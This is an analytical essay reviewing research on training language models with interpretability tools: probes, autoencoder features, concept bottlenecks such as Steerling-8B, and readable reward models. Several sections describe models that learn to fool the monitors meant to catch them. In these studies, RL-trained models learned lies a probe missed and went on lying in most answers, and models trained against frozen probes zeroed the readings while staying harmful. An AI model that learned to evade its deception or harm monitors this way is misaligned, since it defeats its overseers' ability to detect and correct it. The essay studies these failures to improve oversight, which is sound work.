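Ordinary training on the financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers on separate test prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. The penalty worked better when the layers after the penalised one were frozen, cutting misaligned answers from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. The models still gave the bad financial advice they were trained to give, so the penalty hadn't simply stopped them from learning.

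This account does well on the rival test, since penalising random features, or features that had merely changed a lot, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. It also passes a prediction test. The 20 features came from training on financial advice, but penalising them reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. The steering experiments had therefore identified something these kinds of training share. Ustaomeroglu and Qu were testing their own method, and one of the two language models that judged the answers had also helped select the features, but they used separate prompts for selection and testing.

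The account is still incomplete. Misalignment gradually returned during longer training, even with strong penalties and the later layers frozen. Other features in the same layer could now produce it, and penalising these as well as the original 20 kept it lower. The 20 features were evidently a common route to misalignment but not the only one, and the short training run hadn't revealed the others.

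Results like these may also apply to fewer models than they seem to. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. If a method prevents emergent misalignment in a model chosen because it reliably develops it, that doesn't show the method can explain why most other models don't reliably develop it.

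### How much the labels contribute

In these experiments, researchers sometimes understood a model better without improving its behaviour, and sometimes the reverse. Ferrao's adapter gave researchers a partial view of what it had learned but made the models much worse at answering questions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu prevented most of the misalignment in short training runs without using any labels. Bhalla and colleagues correctly predicted four strange habits but could significantly reduce only one of them, so an account in labelled features can be right even when acting on it fails to improve the model.

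The experiments show that patterns of feature activity in preference data can indicate, before training, which way some behaviours will move, and that features selected by steering can indicate which internal changes to block. Both findings are more than a convincing story, because they held in new cases where they could have failed. These findings concern the features, and the evidence for the labels is narrower. Labels led researchers to look for broken links and fan fiction, which is useful when nobody can read 260,000 pairs of answers. But the labels did not identify which examples were responsible, and they were a poor guide to how Ferrao's adapter would change an answer about jazz.

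None of these results establishes why a trained model is safe. Most of the successful forecasts were about faults that training would add, and no one forecast which harmful requests a trained model would still answer.

Researchers could directly measure how much the labels help people predict what training will change. They could give one group the labelled clusters from a preference dataset and another group the same clusters with example answers but no labels, then ask both to predict how each behaviour on a list will change. After training the model, they could count how often each group was right.

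## Do the readings stay accurate when models are trained on them?

An accurate label for a component can become inaccurate during training, especially if the training uses that component. Suppose a developer penalises high readings from a probe that detects flattery. Training then favours any change to the network that lowers the readings, whether the model flatters people less or represents flattery in a way the probe doesn't detect.

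In a toy model, a probe reads one number in the activations, and later layers use another to produce flattery. Both numbers are 4 in flattering answers and 0 in plain ones, so "flattery" is an accurate label for the probe. If training penalizes the probe's reading, it can bring the penalty to zero by moving the activations from (4, 4) to (0, 0), which stops the flattery, or to (0, 4), which leaves it unchanged. The training record looks the same in both cases, but the label is wrong in the second, even though the probe hasn't changed.

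### Drift that nobody rewards

Readings can also become outdated even when training doesn't reward changing them, because training alters the network they come from. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model kept 94 to 97% of its 1,000 most frequently active features after reinforcement learning on maths and code. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports higher turnover, at about 28% of active features.

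The two results are closer than they look. The 28% figure is one minus 0.716, which is the number of features active both before and after training divided by the number active at either time. If the same number of features were active before and after, about 83% of those active before training were still active afterward. Drift in that study was also several times larger near the output than in the early layers, so the layer a developer reads may matter a good deal.

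A feature can stay among the most active even if it starts responding to different texts, so these figures don't show that the labels stayed accurate. Probes can fail much faster. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. Correcting for the shift in activations restored the readings, so the model still held the information, but a developer would have had to know that the probes needed recalibrating.

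### When good behaviour is the easiest path

Advocates reply that a reading can stay accurate if good behaviour is easier for a model to learn than how to produce a misleading reading. McGrath calls this principle not fighting gradient descent, and concedes that simply projecting a concept out of the gradient violates it and fails. In Goodfire's essay, McGrath also concedes that if developers train directly through a probe, at least naively, "the model will simply learn to fool the probe".

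A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, who had worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, refined Nanda's point about the path of least resistance. The commenter argued that if the model has an acceptable way to do well, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that way is to learn, which is "a much lower bar" than being nearly perfect.

The formula for the tilt of the starting model lets us put rough numbers on this. For any two kinds of answer,

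- odds after training = odds before training × exp(difference in reward / β)

where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model tells the truth in 80% of its answers and lies in 20%, and a detector catches 90% of the lies. Undetected lies then make up 2% of answers, or one for every 40 truthful ones. Truthful answers earn 1 and caught lies earn −1.

If an undetected lie earns a reward of 1, as the truth does, the odds of an undetected lie against the truth stay at 1 to 40 for any β. When β is 0.5, caught lies nearly vanish, and the total share of lies falls from 20% to about 3%. Training against the detector has made the model more honest, and the detector is no less accurate on the lies that remain possible.

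If an undetected lie earns 2, its odds grow by a factor of exp(1/β):

| Lies the detector catches | β | Undetected lies after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 16% of answers |
| 50% | 0.5 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 79% |

So the easiest-path argument holds when good behaviour earns as much reward as producing a misleading reading. When it earns less, the outcome depends on how many misleading answers the starting model would give and how far training lets the model drift from that starting point. These results assume ideal training. A real run will approach them only if the model comes across the undetected lies and learns what they have in common.

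### Lie detectors that help to choose the preferred answers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a case in which undetected lies receive the highest reward. They work at the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI and were studying the risks of training with lie detectors more than promoting it. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its chief financial officer asks the assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's instructions mention the incident, so an answer that denies it is clearly a lie.

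Researchers trained a probe on 5% of the data to detect lies from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, then used it to help label the rest. The labelling imitated reviewers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth but dislike a lie the detector has exposed. Undetected lies scored 2, truthful answers 1 and detected lies −1. With these scores, an undetected lie beat the truth in about 73% of comparisons. The researchers then trained models on these preferences, using either reinforcement learning or off-policy preference training, in which the model learns only from existing answers.

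Three of the trained models illustrate how much the results varied:

| Training | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Average value of a lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

With the values Cundy and Gleave assigned, a lie is worth 2 − 3t on average if the detector catches a share t of lies. That is more than the truth is worth only when t is below one third, so a model that couldn't tell which lies would get through should have become honest with the 57% detector. The trained model lied in 93% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies, so the model had evidently learned which kinds of lie the detector would miss.

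Cundy and Gleave found that honesty depended partly on the lie detector's accuracy. Reinforcement learning produced deception rates above 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but mostly honest models when it caught more than 90%. Exploration also mattered. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to each prompt and finds out which score well. Off-policy training, which gives the model no such feedback, kept deception under 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

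The last condition was how closely training held the model to an honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a stronger penalty for drifting from that starting point brought deception down towards zero, while models trained with a weaker penalty lied about 90% of the time. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

These thresholds will probably not carry over exactly to other models. When reinforcement learning used a more informative reward model, it needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest model. A more capable system might similarly learn to lie from fewer undetected lies. But detectors were more accurate on larger models. The study was also limited to one dataset, simulated reviewers and starting models that developers had already trained to be honest.

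In the 57% case, many of the model's lies scored below the cut-off used in training but well above truthful answers, so the detector could still have caught them at a lower cut-off, though with more false alarms. A developer who kept the old cut-off would have concluded that the model was honest, even though it almost always lied.

### A detector built from labelled features

Cundy and Gleave also built a detector from features whose labels suggested that they should detect lies. They searched an autoencoder's labels for words such as "lie" and "deceit", which gave them 1,598 features, and trained a classifier on how strongly these fired. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. (A coin toss would give 0.5.)

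The detector built from labelled features had an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the one that used raw activations. This means the first ranked a lie and a truthful answer in the wrong order in about 1 in 10 pairs, and the second in about 1 in 140. Raw activations also did much better with only 300 labelled examples, although the researchers had thought that features already selected for relevance might have an advantage when examples were scarce.

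This comparison doesn't show whether the labels or the autoencoder made the detector built from labelled features less accurate. The useful information might have been in features with other labels, or in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Either way, the lower accuracy is a problem for training honest models with features labelled "deception", because whether training produced honest models depended partly on the detector's accuracy.

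### Probes that read a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as rewards to try to stop Google's Gemma-3-12B from making up facts in long answers. This was Goodfire's first detailed demonstration of intentional design. The researchers all worked at Goodfire, so the company was testing a method it promotes.

In their system, one probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and the reward combines these grades with checks that the text is readable and specific. The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search. They estimate that using Gemini itself for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000,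 whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text. (A frozen probe, by contrast, stays fixed itself but may read the model being trained.) Because the copy never changed, the model being trained could gain reward only by writing different text, not by changing how its own activations represented falsehoods.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from changes in the model's own behavior. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves, with the probes selecting the best of 32 attempts. Even the original model hallucinated roughly 30% less when it ran with the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections.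 Someone who uses the trained model without the probes gets only the 10% reduction. That reduction seems to be a real improvement and not just the result of vaguer answers, since the model made almost exactly as many factual claims as before.

The probes still worked after training. The reward probes picked out good corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy, though this comparison used a single training run. When the probe for false claims read the trained model, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. We can't tell whether this probe had become less accurate, because the only figure from before training is an AUC of 0.94, which is a different measure and came from a tidier test. Training also put less pressure on this probe than on the reward probes, because it never directly rewarded the model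 for changing the probe's reading.

The experiment shows that, over 360 training steps, learning to handle false claims was easier for the model than learning to write text that misled the probes. Prasad and colleagues claim this in the paper and warn that further training might change the result. Goodfire's web summary, also titled *Features as Rewards*, concludes more broadly that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't quite show this, since changing its representations would not have helped the model. Gemini also judged the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made would have affected both the probes and the evaluation, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

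Reading a frozen copy of the model isn't enough to protect a probe. Cundy and Gleave's detector read only the original model, and some of their trained models still learned to write lies that it missed. Incentives more likely explain why Goodfire's results were different. Cundy and Gleave's models got more reward for an undetected lie than for the truth, while in Goodfire's system a good correction could get as much reward as a misleading one.

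### Probes that read the model in training

It is riskier to read the model that is being trained, because training can then act on the activations directly. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They used two models that readily answered harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and Mistral 7B. With a single probe, they added this penalty at each token:

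- penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is the probe's reading, which is positive when the probe detects harm. A reading of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and readings of −1 or lower add nothing. Another term in the loss discouraged drift from the original model on harmless text.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the toy case of (0, 4), where the reading becomes perfect but the behaviour remains. When the researchers kept refitting the probes as the models changed, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, refitted probes raised the honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe.

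New probes trained afterward could still read the models, although Nanda had worried that repeated refitting might leave a model no probe could read. The new probes had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and did nearly as well on dishonesty as on the original models. New probes could also detect harmfulness in the models that had evaded the frozen probes. These tests used text of the same kind as the probes' training examples, and the paper leaves open what stronger training would do.

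Even when the readings were useful, they didn't show what the models had learned. The harmfulness readings fell even though explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' responses to harmful requests. When asked for bomb-making instructions, one model responded as if "bomb" meant a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses were garbled, especially Mistral's. The honesty experiment went better, with coherent answers that corrected false premises.

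Training on probes may be safer when the probes only choose between finished answers. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model write five answers to each toxic comment, then trained it to prefer the one that a probe rated least toxic. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%. Held-out probes, which had played no part in training, still detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.94, or 0.99 when ten probes had chosen the answers together. When an ordinary text classifier chose the answers, the toxic share fell further, to 11%, but the AUC of the held-out probes was 0.87.

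Training that didn't use the activations reduced the accuracy of the readings more than training on a probe did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to favor the outputs a probe scores higher encourages it to keep the distinction the probe detects. Their explanation is a guess about noisy results from one run, and toxicity is much easier to detect from the text than deception. Still, the results suggest that keeping a tool out of training, as some critics recommend, won't necessarily keep it accurate.

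### A steering direction that weakens

Training can also weaken a direction's effect on behaviour. To teach models to refuse harmful requests, Bhalla and colleagues steered them towards refusal while training them on the preferred answers, some of which complied with such requests. They then steered the trained models at a range of strengths, measured how often the models refused, and found that the refusal direction had become less effective.

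Suppose the log-odds of refusing are −1.4 without steering and rise by 2.8 for each unit of steering. One unit then raises the refusal rate from 20% to 80%. If training halves the effect of steering, the same unit raises the rate only to 50%. A developer who relied on the old measurement would overestimate their control.

Bhalla and colleagues then computed a new refusal direction from the trained model. Steering with it was also less effective than steering had been before training, but the drop was smaller than with the old direction. The old direction had failed partly because it no longer matched the model's own, but refusal had also become harder to control along any direction they computed this way. They suggest that because the training data taught the opposite of what they wanted, training favored changes that counteracted the steering.

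The researchers had more success when they steered the model towards refusal on the rejected answers. Some of these answers were refusals, so the steering accounted for behaviour that the data taught the model to avoid, and the model had less to unlearn. This version preserved a usable direction, as we would expect from the easiest-path argument. But the result covers only refusal, and the researchers came up with the explanation after their original method had disappointed them.

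### Explanations written before training ended

Suppose a developer writes, halfway through training, that a model is becoming honest because its honesty feature is getting stronger. Even if this is true at the time, later training can change which texts activate the feature, what cut-off separates lies from truth, and how strongly the feature affects the model's answers. The developer would need to repeat the relevance and intervention tests on the finished model before applying the explanation to it.

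Fitting a new probe helps, but it requires examples that the developer already knows to be honest or dishonest. Those examples should include the finished model's own answers, since a probe may detect lies in an old dataset but miss the kind the model has learned to tell. If the new probe works, it shows that the model still distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, but not that the old feature still marks the difference or that the model became honest for the reason the developer gave.

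Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model avoids most of the drift, because the copy doesn't change. But the readings then describe only how the original model represents the new text. In the hallucination experiment, higher rewards during training meant that the original Gemma's activations looked more like those for a successful correction. The rewards didn't show what was happening inside the trained model when it wrote that correction. To learn that, a developer has to examine the trained model's own activations, which training can change.

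## Building named concepts into the model or the reward

In most of the experiments so far, a network learned its features first and people named them later, so the names could be wrong or go out of date. Developers can instead choose the concepts first, supply examples of each, and train the network to compute its answers from those concepts. Nobody then has to guess what a component stands for. This is the strongest version of the proposal, and researchers have studied it for years, mostly on images.

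### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two steps:

- ĉ = g(x)
- ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, g scores it on a fixed list of concepts, and f computes the answer from those scores alone. In one test, x was a knee X-ray, ĉ held scores for ten signs of arthritis such as bone spurs, and ŷ was the severity of the arthritis from 0 to 3. Radiologists had already rated the ten signs on each of 36,369 X-rays. In the other, the model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

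Developers can train the two steps independently, so that g learns to match the human ratings and f learns to predict the answer from the ratings themselves. Or they can train both jointly, by lowering

- task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training lets the network adjust its version of a concept to suit the task.

The bottleneck is meant to let people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, they can change the bone spur score, and f recomputes the severity. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by supplying the true values of two of the ten signs, the typical error fell from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. In effect, the intervention test is built into the model. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays and reduced it only slightly on the birds, where the jointly trained model misidentified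 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. When the researchers changed the backgrounds behind the birds, the bottleneck models misidentified about 48%, against 63% for the ordinary network.

### How a score can carry more than its name

The bottleneck limits f to the concept scores, but a score can carry information that the named concept doesn't include. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a model has to tell robins from sparrows using only the concept "has wings". All the birds have wings, so the true concept doesn't distinguish them, and f should be right half the time. But g can learn to score robins 0.8 and sparrows 0.7, and f can learn to answer "robin" when the score is above 0.75. The model then identifies every bird correctly, and the concept still looks accurate because any score above 0.5 counts as "has wings".

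Joint training favours this code. If g scored every bird 1, the concept loss would be zero, but f could do no better than chance, for a task loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With the code, the task loss can fall almost to zero, while the concept loss rises only to 0.29, the average of −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.7. With λ at 1, the total falls from 0.69 to about 0.29. A large enough λ would make the total higher with this code than without it, but g could use 0.99 and 0.98 instead, for a concept loss of only 0.015.

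The code also means that correcting a concept score can make the model's prediction wrong. If someone corrects a sparrow's score for "has wings" from 0.7 to 1, the score rises above 0.75 and the model classifies the sparrow as a robin.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

- I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the right answer, c is the concept as a plain yes or no, and H is the uncertainty that remains. If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty. The score removes it, so one bit leaks. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal this, because leakage doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore proposes training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's scores. If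 the scores predict the answer better than the truth does, they must contain something extra.

### Experiments on leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made a similar comparison on the knee X-rays, using one concept at a time. Predictions from a radiologist's rating of a single sign had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the sign. Jointly trained models with only that sign in the bottleneck had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten. So almost everything the model needed could pass through a single score, whichever sign the score was named after. Independently trained models didn't show this advantage.

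They also estimated which parts of a photograph affected each score, and found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This evidence is weaker. They concede that their tools may not suit bottleneck models. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) also points out that all birds of a species have the same annotations in this dataset. A model could therefore recognise the species first and infer the wing pattern from it.

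Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits without any 4s or 5s. They trained g to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and only afterwards trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using those scores. Neither concept was true of any image, so f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is a 4" score than one that doesn't, and f used those differences.

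In another experiment, the right answer depended on three unrelated concepts, and Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model only two of them. The true values of those two predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two named concepts also encoded the third. Adding an unnamed slot to the bottleneck didn't reliably remove the missing concept from those scores.

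### Closing the leak, or living with it

The obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or no. In the bird example, 0.7 and 0.8 both become yes, and the code disappears. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on the bird photographs. They also tried predicting the concepts one after another, so that g could learn which ones go together:

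| What f receives | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training with λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Scores, joint training with λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes or no, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the model almost never predicted every concept correctly, yet it identified 82% of the birds. Supplying the true concepts made the jointly trained models worse but improved the models that used yes-or-no concepts. Predicting the concepts in sequence recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

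This only partly solves the problem, because a long list of yes-or-no answers can describe an image well whatever the questions are. Mahinpei and colleagues drew 100 random dividing lines through the space of possible images and treated the side an image fell on as a "concept". A model using these meaningless concepts could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time when the concepts were yes-or-no answers, and 92% of the time when they were scores. A model that does well with named concepts may therefore be using them only to describe the input, so good accuracy is little evidence that the names matter.

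Yes-or-no concepts also fail if the list is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed concepts to cover what the list leaves out, and found that corrections still worked. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) warn that an unrestricted side channel improves performance but brings leakage back.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should accept some leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete. A model designed not to leak identified 47.6% of the birds using only 22 of the bird concepts. A second model, which used 500 unnamed numbers alongside the same 22 concepts, identified 73.3% and responded better to corrections. The second model's training penalized wrong answers given after the true concepts were filled in. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs that counted most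 for each species, about as many as two non-leaking models that started from different random weights.

This refutes the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. It's a weaker defence of the explanation, because much of the extra accuracy probably comes from outside the 22 concepts, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't show what the 500 unnamed numbers contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the non-leaking model explains no more. That seems right for identifying birds, but someone who claims a model is safe needs to know that nothing in the unexplained part makes it unsafe.

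### Steerling-8B

A language model needs far more than 112 concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Guide Labs' Steerling-8B as the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. Most of it is an ordinary network, which turns the text into activations. Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the activations as a sum, which Guide Labs gives on its software page as

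- known features + unknown features + ε

The known features are the directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by its concept's score, and ε is a small correction. The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of these activations, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each part.

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Guide Labs says that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This is true only if those include concepts that nobody chose. According to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model also uses about 100,000 concepts that it learned during training, and a remainder. Researchers interpret each of these concepts afterwards by looking at which words it makes more likely, so its name is a guess.

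How much passes through the named concepts depends on what we count. The concept module holds 4% of the model's parameters, so most of the computation happens in an ordinary network before any concept appears. At the output, Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each prediction that flows through concepts rather than the remainder, and report that this share rises as models get larger.

Even when named concepts supply most of each token's score, the unnamed part can decide which token the model picks, because the choice depends on the difference between the scores. Suppose the model is about to answer a harmful request with either "No" or "Sure". "No" gets 6 points from named concepts and 1 from the unnamed part, while "Sure" gets 5.5 and 2. Named concepts supply 86% of the score for "No" and 73% for "Sure", and on their own they would lead the model to refuse. But the unnamed part gives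 "Sure" the higher total, 7.5 to 7, so the model says "Sure".

Another difference is that software annotated Steerling's training text, whereas radiologists annotated the X-rays. Madsen and colleagues' software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into the list of concepts. A model trained on the result then labelled more than a trillion tokens. If that model labels text as honest because its tone is sincere, Steerling will learn the same error under the name "honesty".

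Guide Labs makes strong claims for the design. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company says controlling concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers from 80% to 29%. However, one of its two techniques copies the whole pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the prompt. This may be a good way to produce refusals, but it doesn't show that the individual concepts do what their names suggest. The company also concedes that it has focused on safety rather than on how these edits affect the model's other abilities.

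A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Each active concept does contribute to the output through the sum, which partly answers the objection, but it is harder to establish whether a concept's effect matches its name.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this from outside the company. They gave Steerling 132 descriptions of medical emergencies written by a doctor. It recognised 47 and missed 85. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that type of emergency and set them to various levels. Surprisingly, setting them to zero worked best, correcting 17 of the 85 misses but spoiling 25 of the 47 correct answers. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29,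 and the difference between the chosen and random concepts was not statistically significant.

The chosen concepts failed the rival test, though the experiment has weaknesses. The researchers chose the concepts by their activity rather than their names. They also call the concept list medical, although Guide Labs built it from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. They mention removing randomness from the model's writing only for experiments on a different model, so some of Steerling's changed answers may be due to chance. Still, a developer can't assume that changing a built-in concept will have the effect its name implies.

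### Rewards that people can read

Developers can also leave the model as it is and build the named concepts into the reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score answers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier reward models that predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity and combine them in a weighted sum. The paper argues that the ratings are expensive to collect and that nobody can see what goes into each one.

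Their own design, SARM, replaces the ratings with autoencoder features:

- r(x, y) = Σ_i w_i z_i

Here z_i is the strength of feature i at the end of answer y, and w_i is a weight learned from preference data. In the largest version, at most 192 of about 65,000 features are active for any answer, so a developer can list everything that contributed to its reward. On a benchmark that tests whether reward models rank better answers first, this version scored 73.6, ahead of every other model in the comparison, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3. Replacing the autoencoder with a random layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features improve the score.

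The feature names are less reassuring, because GPT-4o wrote them after training. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations". The texts that activate it include a warning never to request sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer reading the label would think SARM rewards ethics, but a model might earn some of that reward by ending its response politely.

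Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of one safety-related feature. Rewards rose on a safety dataset and hardly changed on an unrelated one, which shows that the edit was specific. But training depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so raising the reward equally for all of them has no effect. The relevant measure is how much the edit widened the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers.

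Suppose, though, that every name is right and the reward is the average of two scores, "helpful" and "honest". A plain answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for honesty, so its reward is 0.7. A vague answer scores 0.5 for helpfulness but 0.95 for honesty, because the honesty scorer detects nothing false in it, so its reward is 0.725. Suppose also that the starting model gives the two answers equally often and that β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.05. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of the vague answer by exp(0.025/0.05), or about 1.65, and the model chooses it 62% of the time. Someone who had read the formula would know what the developer wanted but would not have foreseen that training would make the model vaguer.

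But they could find the cause quickly by comparing the two scores for each answer, which they couldn't do with a single unexplained number. A readable reward therefore helps people find faults in the training signal. It doesn't explain the trained model, because two models can earn the same reward on the training prompts in different ways and behave differently elsewhere. A ranking benchmark like the one Zhang and colleagues used can't show which of these ways a model will learn.

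### Which objections return

Choosing the names first gives developers a good answer to the objection that many labels fit the same examples. They can decide what counts as honest, collect answers that are honest but don't sound honest, and test the concept on them before using it. SARM's features and Steerling's discovered concepts lack this advantage. An exact sum also makes it harder to report only the flattering features, since anyone can check the full list, though few people will read thousands of entries.

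The objection that training can learn things outside the labels fully applies here. Nanda worries that a feature's exact strength could carry hidden information, which is the same problem as in the example of the robin at 0.8 and the sparrow at 0.7. Developers can prevent this by making each concept yes-or-no, but if the list of concepts is incomplete, they then have to accept a less capable model or add a component without named concepts.

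Sceptics also argued that a true label on one part of a model doesn't tell us how the whole model will behave. A strict bottleneck partly answers this objection, because anyone can see how f weighs "honesty" against "agreeing with the user". But g is still an ordinary network, and nobody knows how it will score an unfamiliar conversation. A model could always follow the rule "never send a message that scores above 0.5 for deception" and still deceive people whenever g gave a deceptive message a low score.

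## Can people tell a true account from a persuasive one?

Sceptics who call labelled features a convincing story partly mean that developers would be just as satisfied with the account if it were false. Researchers can test this by giving people explanations that the researchers already know to be good or bad, or by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it.

### What makes an explanation satisfying

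In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things such as zippers and can openers work. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. This overestimation, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

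One suggested cause, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. An accurate label shows a developer what a component does but not how it works. A review, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, adds that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily look up. A searchable list of labels makes a lot of information about a model easy to look up.

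Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying. They gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a reason, such as that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while a bad one only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing to the reasoning. All groups preferred the good explanations, but the neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, though not to the 48 experts.

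Later results are mixed. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reported that most attempts to replicate this and a related finding had failed. In its experiments, people judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and poor when it didn't. But a 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found a small, reliable effect among laypeople. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) includes an online study of 430 people, in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

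More worryingly, their participants gave bad explanations an average rating of 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, even though those explanations explained nothing. Good explanations averaged 0.89. Experts were less impressed by the neuroscience, but they weren't significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad.

"The model lies less because its honesty feature rose" resembles the sentence about brain circuitry, since both name a part of the system and link it to a familiar idea. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites a closer case, in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label for the thing being explained. But the psychologists made sure that their additions were irrelevant, whereas a feature label may be informative. The experiments show that people's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that its label is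 informative, as Trout argued, but they don't show that labels are uninformative.

### People who work with explanations of models

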